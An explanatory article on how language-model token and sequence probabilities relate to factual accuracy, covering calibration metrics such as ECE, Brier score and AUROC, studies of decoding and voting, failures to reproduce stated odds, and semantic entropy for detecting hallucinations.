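# Language Model Probability, Factual Accuracy and the Display of Confidence

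## What a model's probability measures and how calibration is tested

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and a sampling procedure picks one of them. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on models of this kind. Because the model already computes these probabilities, using them to estimate how far to trust an answer takes little extra computation. Researchers use them to look for errors, and some interfaces show them to readers as colours or percentages. However, a token's probability measures how expected the wording is given the text before it, not whether the finished sentence is true, and only testing can show how closely the probabilities track accuracy. Many such tests concern calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. For example,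 80% of the answers that a calibrated system gives with 80% confidence are right.

### From one token to a whole answer

The computation starts with a raw score, the logit, for every token in the model's vocabulary. Vocabularies are large: Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, give a figure of 199,997 tokens for OpenAI's. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, write L(y; x) for the logit of token y after the text x, which gives

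P(y | x) = exp L(y; x) / Σ exp L(z; x), with the sum running over every token z in the vocabulary.

If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities always add up to one, so a token can have a low probability simply because several other tokens would fit equally well.

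Some companies that sell access to their models return the logarithms of the token probabilities ("logprobs"). *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) reports that OpenAI and DeepSeek returned them for only the 20 most probable tokens at each step. Plaut and colleagues could not get any probabilities for OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini.

The probability of a whole answer as worded, its sequence probability, is the product of its token probabilities, each computed on the prompt x and the tokens already written:

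p(y₁ … yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

A model might answer the question "What is the capital of Scotland?", an example from Herbold and Lemmerich, with "It is Edinburgh." With invented probabilities of 0.5 for "It", 0.9 for "is", 0.8 for "Edinburgh" and 0.9 for the full stop, the probability of this four-token sequence is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.324. If the same model gives the one-token answer "Edinburgh" a probability of 0.4, the short answer scores higher than the long one, although both make the same claim. Each additional token with a probability below one lowers the product, so the penalty grows with length. An answer of twenty tokens at 0.9 each has a probability of about 0.12.

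The usual remedy is length normalisation, which replaces the product of n token probabilities with its n-th root, their geometric mean. The fourth root of 0.324 is about 0.75, while the one-token answer stays at 0.4. Normalisation therefore reverses the ranking of the two answers, although the facts about Scotland are the same.

Normalisation also introduces its own bias. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) used Llama 3.1 8B to sort texts from a Yahoo dataset into topics by the probability of each topic's name. The raw product of token probabilities favoured short names such as "Health" and "Sports". The geometric mean favoured "Business & Finance", because "Finance" is almost certain to follow "Business &" and so raises the average. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) found both biases in longer outputs.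 On translation, summarisation and arithmetic tasks, confidence fell with output length when measured by the raw product, but rose when measured by averages over tokens. The quality of translations hardly varied with their length, so in translation, at least, the trend came from the measure rather than from the quality of the output.

### Likely text and true claims

The Scottish example contains three easily confused quantities. The next-token probability of "Edinburgh" after "It is" is 0.8. The sequence probability of "It is Edinburgh." is 0.324. The probability that Edinburgh is the capital of Scotland is a third quantity, which can't be calculated from the probabilities of those four tokens. For example, the 0.5 for "It" halves the sequence probability only because the answer could have opened with another word. (Other wordings of the same answer take a share of the probability, a problem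 discussed in a later section.) A percentage that the model writes into its answer, as in "I am 80% sure", is different from all three. It is generated text like the rest of the answer, so *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) lists it as a separate channel.

Text can be likely without being true because of what models are trained to do. In pretraining, the first and largest phase, a model learns to give high probability to the text in its training collection. Pretraining minimises the average of −log p(x) over those texts, a quantity that doesn't depend on whether they are true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as an approximation to the distribution of the text. A misconception that many people have written down is likely text, and the paper notes that models do reproduce errors from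 their training data.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) suggests that small language models slightly favor correct answers over random errors, but not over consistent ones. Krestnikov trained models from scratch on mathematical problems that the training text solved both correctly and incorrectly, then measured the share of probability they gave the correct solution. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training text would give it 50%. When the errors were random, the largest model, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution 59%. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the correct solution received between 43.5% and 48.8% across all model sizes, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the length of the completions. Common misconceptions are consistent errors, but the models tested are tiny by current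 standards, and it is unclear how far the finding applies to large ones.

A true statement can also be improbable text. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) explain in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* that a sentence's probability depends on both how probable its message is and how the message is worded. "He went to the store" should be more probable than "Cordelia went to the store", because people named Cordelia are rare and "he" could be almost anyone. This difference doesn't depend on who actually went to the store. The effect can even outweigh grammar. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gave the correct sentence "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the incorrect "The moon emerge", since writers on Earth mostly mention one moon. Hu and colleagues were studying grammar, but the same effect explains why a true sentence about an obscure person can get a low probability.

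Facts that follow no pattern are harder still. A person's name doesn't reveal their birthday, so a model can only get the date from its training text. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates, all of them well-formed, ordinary text. The researchers also prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should be expected to get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

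A model's token probabilities may not match the correct probabilities even when the prompt determines them. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) gave models texts about coin flips and dice. For a fair coin, "heads" and "tails" should be equally probable. The best models they tested were poorly calibrated even in simple cases, and the choice, order and frequency of words all affected the probabilities.

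Still, text is loosely tied to truth, partly because false statements cluster. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) examines news articles in which annotators had labelled the events mentioned as certainly true or certainly false. About 2% of the mentions were certainly false, but two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. Once an article contains one false statement, the next is more likely to be false too, and a model that learns this pattern will predict text better and have a lower training loss. This gives some reason to expect the model's probabilities to carry information about truth, but how much they carry has to be measured.

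### Calibration, and four ways to look at a confidence score

Every test of a confidence score needs the score for each answer and a judgement of whether that answer was right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) defines a calibrated predictor as one for which, among the predictions made with confidence p, a fraction p are correct. Calibration is therefore a property of a collection of answers, and a single answer scored at 0.8 does not show that the score was bad, whether the answer is right or wrong. A system can also be calibrated without being accurate, for example if it reports 0.55 for every answer and is right 55% of the time.

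Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining pushes a model towards a limited form of calibration. If the texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability are more or less common in the training data than in the model's own output, adjusting their probabilities to narrow the gap would lower the training loss. Completed pretraining should therefore have closed such gaps. This condition is weak, because a model that gave every possible text the same probability would satisfy it without having learned anything about the language. It also concerns a model straight out of pretraining, before the later training that turns it into an assistant and often disrupts its calibration.

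The simplest way to check calibration is with a reliability diagram. It sorts answers into bins by the model's confidence and plots the share of correct answers in each bin against the bin's average confidence. The model is calibrated where points fall on the diagonal, overconfident where they fall below it, and underconfident where they fall above it.

The expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number. For each bin it takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence, ignores the sign, and weights the gap by the bin's share of the answers:

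ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, accₘ is the share that are correct, confₘ is their average confidence, and N is the total number of answers. The best value is zero.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

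Brier score = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A right answer given with a probability of 0.9 scores 0.01, and a wrong one scores 0.81. A forecaster who always gives 0.5 scores 0.25, which is a useful reference point. Unlike expected calibration error (ECE), the Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the true frequency.

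Discrimination, finally, is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its values. The standard measure has the unwieldy name of area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, but *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win:

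AUROC = Pr(confidence of a right answer > confidence of a wrong answer) + ½ Pr(tie)

Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and scores that perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones give 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling them without changing their order leaves it unchanged. Plaut and colleagues give the extreme example of a model whose confidence is 0.9 on every right answer and 0.8 on every wrong one. Its confidences are badly calibrated, but anyone who knew the rule could use them to identify every error.

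### One hundred answers

An invented example shows how the measures pull apart. A model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with confidence 0.9, and 45 of them are right, or 75%. It gives the other 40 with confidence 0.6, and 26 of those are right, or 65%. The model is overconfident in the upper group by 0.15 and underconfident in the lower one by 0.05, so

ECE = 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11

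For the Brier score, each of the 45 right answers at 0.9 has a squared error of 0.01, and each of the 15 wrong ones has a squared error of 0.81. At 0.6, the squared error is 0.16 for each of the 26 right answers and 0.36 for each of the 14 wrong ones. The total is 0.45 + 12.15 + 4.16 + 5.04 = 21.8, and dividing by the 100 answers gives 0.218.

Replacing all of the model's scores with 0.71 brings ECE to 0, because 71 of the 100 answers are right and confidence then equals accuracy. The Brier score also improves, to 0.206. But identical scores can't help a reader tell which answers are more likely to be right.

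A better repair keeps the two groups and corrects their values from 0.9 to 0.75 and from 0.6 to 0.65. ECE is again 0, and the Brier score falls to 0.2035.

| Confidence scores | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.11 | 0.218 | 0.56 |
| Constant: 0.71 throughout | 0 | 0.206 | 0.50 |
| Corrected: 0.75 and 0.65 | 0 | 0.2035 | 0.56 |

The Brier score is the unpredictability of the outcomes (here 0.71 × 0.29 = 0.2059), plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for sorting the answers into groups with different accuracy. The original scores have a penalty of 0.0145 and a credit of only 0.0024. The credit is small because the groups' accuracies, 75% and 65%, are close. A constant has neither penalty nor credit, so it beats the original scores. The corrected scores keep the credit without the penalty.

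A low ECE alone, then, does not make a score useful. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that a classifier can reach an ECE of zero by ignoring its input and always returning the overall class frequencies. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Putting all 100 original answers in one bin, with an average confidence of 0.78 and an accuracy of 0.71, would lower ECE from 0.11 to 0.07 without any change in the model. Even without bins, a small change in confidence can make ECE jump, as *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) shows with two cases. Suppose one kind of answer is always right, another is always wrong, and both are equally common. If both get a confidence of 0.5, ECE is 0. Changing the confidence to 0.51 for the right answers and 0.49 for the wrong ones raises ECE to 0.49, even though the scores now separate the two kinds perfectly.

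Corrections like those in the table are routine. The influential 2017 paper *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* reported that neural networks had become less well calibrated even as their classification errors fell. It found that a simple correction called temperature scaling often worked best. This method divides all logits by one constant, chosen using examples with known answers. Such corrections depend on the examples used to choose them, so the values 0.75 and 0.65, which fit the 100 questions they came from, may not fit another set.

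*Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 pairs of models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages. The plain likelihood of a statement helped somewhat to separate true from false in English (AUROC 0.725) but barely helped in Hindi (0.550). The paper's own score compares a statement's likelihood after a prompt that announces a factual statement with its likelihood after a prompt that announces a non-factual one. Rare names and odd phrasing should affect both likelihoods about equally, so their effects should largely cancel. This score raised the AUROC to 0.778 in English and 0.581 in Hindi.

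| Srey and colleagues' score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.158 | 0.231 | 0.778 |
| Hindi | 0.060 | 0.248 | 0.581 |
| Thai | 0.064 | 0.246 | 0.601 |

The method does not work better in Hindi and Thai than in English, despite its much lower ECE in those two languages. Its Brier scores there are just under 0.25, the result of assigning 0.5 to every statement, and Srey and colleagues suggest that the ECE is low partly because the scores cluster near the middle of the range. ECE also depended on the mix of true and false statements. About half of the original statements were false, and ECE rose from about 0.1 to 0.4 in the most unbalanced mix, where nine in ten statements were either all true or all false. A score that is calibrated on a test set can therefore be badly calibrated for users who ask about other things.

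### The reader's side

Chatbot users usually see none of these numbers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out that users have only the generated text to go by, and ask that every evaluation state which confidence signal it tests. They also checked the technical reports for nine recent model families or releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

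A confidence display shows readers a number, or a colour that stands for one, and they must guess which quantity it represents. *LLMbench* (Berry, 2026) presents a tool of the same name for the close reading of model output. The tool leaves tokens with a probability above roughly 70% plain and counts them as "confident". Below that, the background runs from pale yellow to deep red. This suits Berry's purpose, which is to let scholars see where a text could have gone another way, but someone checking facts could easily mistake the red for doubt about the content. With the invented probabilities for "It is Edinburgh.", such a display would colour "It", at 0.5, and leave "Edinburgh", at 0.8, plain. It would also leave "Glasgow" plain if the model had written that with the same probability.

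## Whether likelier answers are more often right: a 2026 test on six benchmarks

A display that colours improbable words is useful for checking facts only if improbable text is more often wrong. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, tested this for whole answers and found that it depends on which answers are compared. A model's more probable answers are often more accurate when compared across different questions, but among many answers to the same question, the more probable ones are usually no better than the rest. Making a model write more probable text also doesn't reliably make it more accurate.

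The models came from three families with downloadable weights: Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo3. The paper lists 14 models and gives that total in one place, but gives 12 in another. Half are base models, which have only been pretrained, and half are post-trained assistants. They answered up to 500 questions from each of six benchmarks: MATH500 (mathematics problems), GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU (only the algebra, anatomy and astronomy questions), MedQA (medical exam questions), HumanEval (short Python programs) and IFEval (following instructions, such as those about format).

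Zenn and Geiping compared eight decoding methods, which are ways of turning a model's probabilities into text. Four work token by token. Low-temperature sampling exaggerates the differences between token probabilities. Top-k sampling draws from the k most probable tokens, top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to p, and ε-sampling draws from tokens above a minimum probability. The other four favor answers that are likely as a whole. Best-of-N writes N answers and keeps the most probable one. Beam search extends several partial answers side by side and drops the least probable. Two versions of power sampling draw whole answers in proportion to a power of their sequence probability.

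### Different questions

For each combination of model, benchmark and decoding method, Zenn and Geiping sorted the answers by the logarithm of their sequence probability and split them into ten groups of equal size. They then correlated each group's average log-probability with its accuracy. The correlation r ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive if groups with higher average log-probability tend to be more accurate. For the base version of Qwen3-8B with one of the power-sampling methods, r was close to 1 on MATH500, smaller but positive on GPQA, HumanEval, MedQA and MMLU, and negative on IFEval.

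Decoding methods other than beam search made little difference to this pattern. Post-training mattered more. Post-trained models had mostly positive correlations, including small ones on IFEval, where the base models' correlations were negative and often large. Zenn and Geiping suggest that the base models may have been trained on few examples of instruction following, or that they give high probability to natural continuations that break the formatting rules.

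The correlation r shows whether accuracy rises steadily with probability, not how well probability separates right answers from wrong ones. Averaging within groups removes the scatter of individual answers, so r can be near 1 even when the separation is poor. For example, the hundred invented answers in the previous section fell into two groups, with accuracies of 65% and 75%. Two points always lie on a line, so their grouped correlation would be exactly 1, although the AUROC was only 0.56. Zenn and Geiping also computed rank correlations on the ungrouped answers and found the same pattern with less extreme values.

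The correlations tended to be higher where the models were more accurate. Across all combinations of model, benchmark and method, accuracy correlated with the probability-correctness correlation at r = 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for post-trained ones. Results from the same benchmark cluster together, and there were only six benchmarks, so some of this link may reflect other differences between the benchmarks. If the link is real, probability would be least useful for detecting errors where they are most common. Zenn and Geiping were somewhat surprised that the base models did worse here, since base models have a reputation for better calibration.

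### The same question again

Zenn and Geiping took 32 answers to each question, all sampled at low temperature, and computed the rank correlation between log-probability and correctness separately for each question. For both base and post-trained models, the correlations were spread symmetrically around zero, meaning that likelier answers were more often wrong on about as many questions as they were more often right. The average correlation was above zero only on MATH500. Correlations tended to be higher on questions that the model mostly got right, but they varied widely.

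Some invented numbers show how probability can work across questions and fail within them. Suppose that a model answers an easy question and a hard one five times each, and that its answers have the following length-normalised probabilities:

| Question | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.80, 0.75, 0.65, 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Hard | 0.20 | 0.30, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10 |

On the easy question, the right answers average 0.70, as does the wrong one. On the hard question, both averages are 0.20. The correlation within each question is therefore zero, and choosing the likelier of a right and a wrong answer to the same question picks the right one half the time. Across all ten answers, however, the right ones average 0.60 and the wrong ones 0.30. The correlation is then 0.58 and the AUROC is 0.80, entirely because of the gap between the two questions.

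Such a score can even be perfectly calibrated. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, imagine a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5%. If every answer to an easy question has a confidence of 0.95 and every answer to a hard one has 0.05, the scores are perfectly calibrated but can't help anyone choose between two answers to the same question.

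Suppose a reader sees only the wrong answer to the easy question, with its probability of 0.70. The probability is high because the question is easy for the model, and the reader can't tell from it that this answer is one of the exceptions. If the reader asks again and gets a different answer at 0.75, the higher number is little reason to switch. The reader also needs to know what counts as high. Zenn and Geiping's positive correlations hold among answers by one model to questions from one benchmark, but someone who asks a chatbot for a proof, a recipe and a date has no common scale for comparing the probabilities of the answers.

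Pooled test results can hide this weakness. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested five models that write out long reasoning before they answer, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. They scored answers by how sharply the model favoured its top tokens, rather than by sequence probability. One of the best scores was the gap between the logits of the most probable and the twentieth most probable token, averaged over the answer. On this score, a right answer ranked above a wrong answer to a different question in 80.1% of pairs, but above a wrong answer to the same question in only 58.3%. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, almost the same as the first figure, because about 99% of the pairs came from different questions.

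Questions that a model always or never gets right account for part of the difference. With all questions included, Zhou and colleagues could use the score to tell which of two questions the model answered more accurately 74.0% of the time. This fell to 66.6% when they kept only the questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. They also found that the scores reflected the form of the text. Models were more certain of punctuation, mathematical symbols and digits than of ordinary words, and of the later pieces of a word than of its first piece. Two equally good answers can therefore get different scores if one contains more formulas.

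Zenn and Geiping tested small models, with about 8 billion parameters or fewer. They limited answers to 3,072 tokens and switched off Qwen3's extended reasoning in most tests, because with it the models often reached the limit before giving an answer. Zhou and colleagues found the same weak link between probability and correctness among answers to the same question in models that had up to 32 billion parameters and reasoned at length, so the weakness is not confined to small models that answer directly. It remains open whether the same holds for the largest current models, which are far larger.

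### Making the text likelier

Most decoding methods have a setting that controls how strongly they favour likely text, such as N in best-of-N. Zenn and Geiping found that adjusting this setting to favour likelier text almost always produced likelier answers, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose. They found no pattern that held across models and benchmarks.

No alternative method reliably beat low-temperature sampling across the benchmarks, even though Zenn and Geiping gave the alternatives an advantage by picking each one's best setting after seeing the results. Power sampling consistently found likelier answers, but they were not always more accurate. Beam search produced long answers with low sequence probabilities, partly because the software corrects for length. When Zenn and Geiping repeated the comparison using average log-probability per token, many individual results changed,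 especially for beam search, but likelier text was still not consistently more accurate.

A formula in the paper helps to explain this. Power sampling replaces the probability p(s | x) of an answer s to the prompt x with p(s | x)^α, rescaled so that the probabilities of all answers add up to one. A larger α favours likely answers more strongly. If f(s) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average of f is the model's accuracy on that prompt, and it changes with α as follows:

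d/dα E[f(s)] = Cov(f(s), log p(s | x))

The covariance on the right is positive only if right answers to this prompt have a higher average log-probability than wrong answers to the same prompt. Differences between questions don't affect it. For example, suppose a model has only two possible answers and gives the right one a probability of 0.6. Power sampling with α = 4 raises this to about 0.84. If the right answer starts at 0.4, the same α lowers its probability to about 0.16. Since the correlations within questions centre on zero, power sampling should raise accuracy on some questions and lower it on others.

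The same weakness affects voting. A technique called self-consistency has a model answer a question several times and selects the most frequent final answer. A variant weights each vote by the answer's probability. In Zenn and Geiping's tests of Qwen3 models on three benchmarks, plain majority voting mostly beat probability-weighted voting when the answers were sampled at low temperature.

Taubenfeld and colleagues got the opposite result, by a small margin. They tested nine post-trained models with 2 to 123 billion parameters on four sets of reasoning problems. Weighting the votes by length-normalised probability raised accuracy by a relative 1.1% with five answers per question and 0.8% with ten. When a right and a wrong answer to the same question were compared, the right one had the higher probability in 59.0% of pairs, against 50% for random scores. Two of the four datasets consist of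 mathematics problems, for which Zenn and Geiping also found a positive correlation. Taubenfeld and colleagues also rescaled the probabilities with a constant tuned for each model. Zhou and colleagues gained about one percentage point over majority voting by using only the last 500 tokens of each answer, where the information about correctness was concentrated. These results probably mean that probability is weakly related to correctness among answers to the same question, and that using it helps a vote slightly under favourable conditions.

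### Marbles, coins and dice

There is no agreed probability that a model should give an answer to a factual question, but in a game of chance the rules fix the odds. Lovering and colleagues gave models a text in which someone reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, then looked at the probability of each colour coming next. "Red" should get about 50%. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave it 99.7%.

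The prompts told the models to match the odds, and most of the post-trained models put nearly all of their probability on the two colours in the text. But a fixed rule that gives 70% to the more numerous colour came closer to the correct odds than any of the 12 models tested. Word order could outweigh the numbers altogether. With 51 purple and 98 white marbles, GPT-4o-mini gave "purple", which came first in the text, a probability of 99.8% instead of the correct 34%.

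For *Certain but not Probable?*, Autumn Toney-Wails and Ryan Wails gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten familiar tasks, such as rolling a die or picking a card. Each model did every task five times with a plain prompt and five times with one that asked for a fair or random result. Every answer was valid, but both models always rolled a 4 and always flipped heads. The table gives the average probability of the models' answers to the second kind of prompt.

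| Task | Correct probability | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Die roll | 0.167 | 0.924 | 0.593 |
| Playing card | 0.019 | 0.13 | 0.994 |
| Month and day | 0.0027 | 0.028 | 0.6 |

Five answers per prompt is a small sample, but the gaps are large. They arise because the probability of the token "4" is the probability that the model will write "4", not the chance that a die will land on 4. All six faces are valid answers, so a model that writes "4" every time would pass a test of validity. To match the die's odds, it would also have to give each face equal probability, which that test doesn't measure.

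Both models could explain the correct odds when asked. A model can find "one in six" a very probable reply to a question about dice and still give "4" a very high probability when asked to roll one, because the explanation is a different text with its own token probabilities.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, measured the gap between describing a distribution and sampling from it. They asked GPT-4o 200 times to choose between A and B with probabilities of 70% and 30%, and it chose A every time. When they asked it to describe the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%. Swapping the two percentages made it choose B, so the percentages affected the answer only by determining which option it always picked. A higher sampling temperature, which evens out the probabilities, can't always fix this. For some of the distributions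 they tested, the top two logits were more than 14 apart. Turning a gap of 14 into a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

Newer models also struggle to draw random numbers from given distributions, according to *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), which tested eleven, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. People are not good at this either. Lovering and colleagues had ten volunteers play a game that rewards unpredictable coin choices, and only 7% of their sequences passed a statistical test of randomness, compared with 19% to 43% for three OpenAI models.

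Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat a failure to reproduce stated odds and a mismatch between confidence and correctness as separate kinds of miscalibration in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*. A model's failure to reproduce the odds of a dice roll therefore doesn't invalidate the positive correlations between probability and correctness on MATH500. But a reader who sees only the probability of a word can't tell whether it reflects a well-known fact or an arbitrary choice, such as GPT-4.1's "heads" in a coin flip.

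## Estimating confidence in a claim rather than a wording: semantic entropy and its rivals

Asked for the capital of France, a language model may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The probabilities of all its possible answers add up to one, so these wordings have to share whatever probability the model gives to Paris. A well-known fact that people phrase in many ways can therefore get a low sequence probability in every one of them. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed adding the shares together again. The probability of a meaning c, given the prompt x, is the sum of the sequence probabilities of its wordings:

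p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), with the sum running over every wording s of c.

Kuhn and colleagues use the term semantic entropy for how widely a model's answers to one question spread over different meanings. They estimate it from a sample of answers because nobody can list every possible wording.

### From ten answers to one number

Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over a set of outcomes. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat:

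H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one outcome has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, ln n, when n outcomes are equally probable. Ordinary entropy counts each wording as a separate outcome, while semantic entropy groups wordings with the same meaning into a single outcome.

The method has three steps. First, the model answers the question several times, sampling with enough randomness for the answers to differ. A second model then groups the answers by meaning, putting two together if each entails the other, so that neither can be true without the other. It reads the question too, because an answer such as "Paris" is not a claim on its own. Kuhn and colleagues used a small model trained to recognise entailment, and its judgements matched their hand labels 92.7% of the time on one dataset and 95.5% on another. The last step is to add up the probabilities within each group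 and compute the entropy over the groups. Where token probabilities are unavailable, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses each group's share of the answers as its probability, so a group with nine answers out of ten gets 0.9.

Suppose that a model answers the question about Scotland's capital ten times, with these invented results:

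| Wording | Answers | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Edinburgh" | 4 | Edinburgh |
| "It is Edinburgh." | 3 | Edinburgh |
| "The capital is Edinburgh." | 2 | Edinburgh |
| "Glasgow" | 1 | Glasgow |

Entropy over wordings = −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 1.28 nats

Entropy over meanings = −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.33 nats

The entropy of four wordings can be at most ln 4, or 1.39, so judging by the first figure, the model would seem about as unsure as it could be, even though nine of its ten answers agree. If five answers had named Edinburgh and five Glasgow, the semantic entropy would have been 0.69.

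All ten answers share this one score, so it can't show whether Edinburgh or Glasgow is right. (Choosing the larger group is the majority voting described in the previous section.) The usual tests of semantic entropy compare answers to different questions, where Zenn and Geiping often found plain sequence probability useful too. An entropy of 0.33 also doesn't mean a 33% chance of error, and Kuhn and colleagues reported AUROC, which measures discrimination, instead of calibration.

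"Semantic Uncertainty" (Kuhn et al., 2023) tested OPT base models with up to 30 billion parameters. For the largest, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on trivia questions and 0.77 on questions about a passage supplied to the model. Counting the different meanings among the answers gave 0.79 and 0.66. The model's ten answers to a trivia question had an average of 3.89 different meanings when it got the question wrong and 1.89 when it got it right.

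### The *Nature* study

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method more widely in *Nature*. They focused on errors they call confabulations, claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that another run of the same prompt may give a different answer. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D.

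In their main test, Farquhar and colleagues gave six post-trained models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, five sets of questions: trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school mathematics. Each model answered 400 test questions from each set in full sentences. Some datasets came with passages, which the researchers withheld because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them. For each question, they sampled one answer at low temperature as the model's answer and ten more at a higher temperature to compute the entropy.

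| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.698 |
| Entropy over wordings, length-normalised | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's activations | 0.687 |

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally to produce its next token. The classifier learned from examples with known answers and did worse on questions from a different dataset. Semantic entropy needs no such examples, and its AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

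Longer texts must first be split into claims, because two biographies of the same person may mention different facts without contradicting each other. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 claims. For each claim, a model generated questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the claim's score was the entropy of the answers, averaged over the questions. The score detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether they were true.

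The grouping can also go wrong. One model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998" when asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. The full date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the method put the two in separate groups and gave a correct answer a high entropy. Whether the difference matters depends on what the user wants to know.

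### Later tests and variants

Scores like these also depend on how researchers decide which answers are right. Kuhn and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it shared enough words with a reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared this kind of marking with human judgement on 200 answers and found that the two agreed poorly, while an AI judge agreed with the humans much more closely. The choice of marker changed the ranking of methods. On Google search questions answered by a Mistral model, the AUROC of perplexity, a score based on the average log-probability per token, fell from 0.852 to 0.584 under the AI judge. Semantic entropy held up better, averaging 0.760 for a Llama model and 0.712 for Mistral, the highest of the six methods compared. However, simple statistics about answer length did about as well, so it is unclear how much of semantic entropy's score comes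 from analysing meaning.

A larger comparison was less favourable. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets. These are the AUROCs of three of them, averaged over the question-answering datasets:

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
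| SAPLMA, a classifier trained on activations | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |

Semantic entropy trailed perplexity, which needs only one answer, on all four models. Li and colleagues drew five extra answers per question, while the *Nature* study drew ten. Their average also includes multiple-choice questions, whose answers can't vary much in wording. The classifier probably benefited too, since each dataset had its own training portion. It is unclear how much of the reversal these differences explain, but semantic entropy's 2024 lead evidently depends on the set-up.

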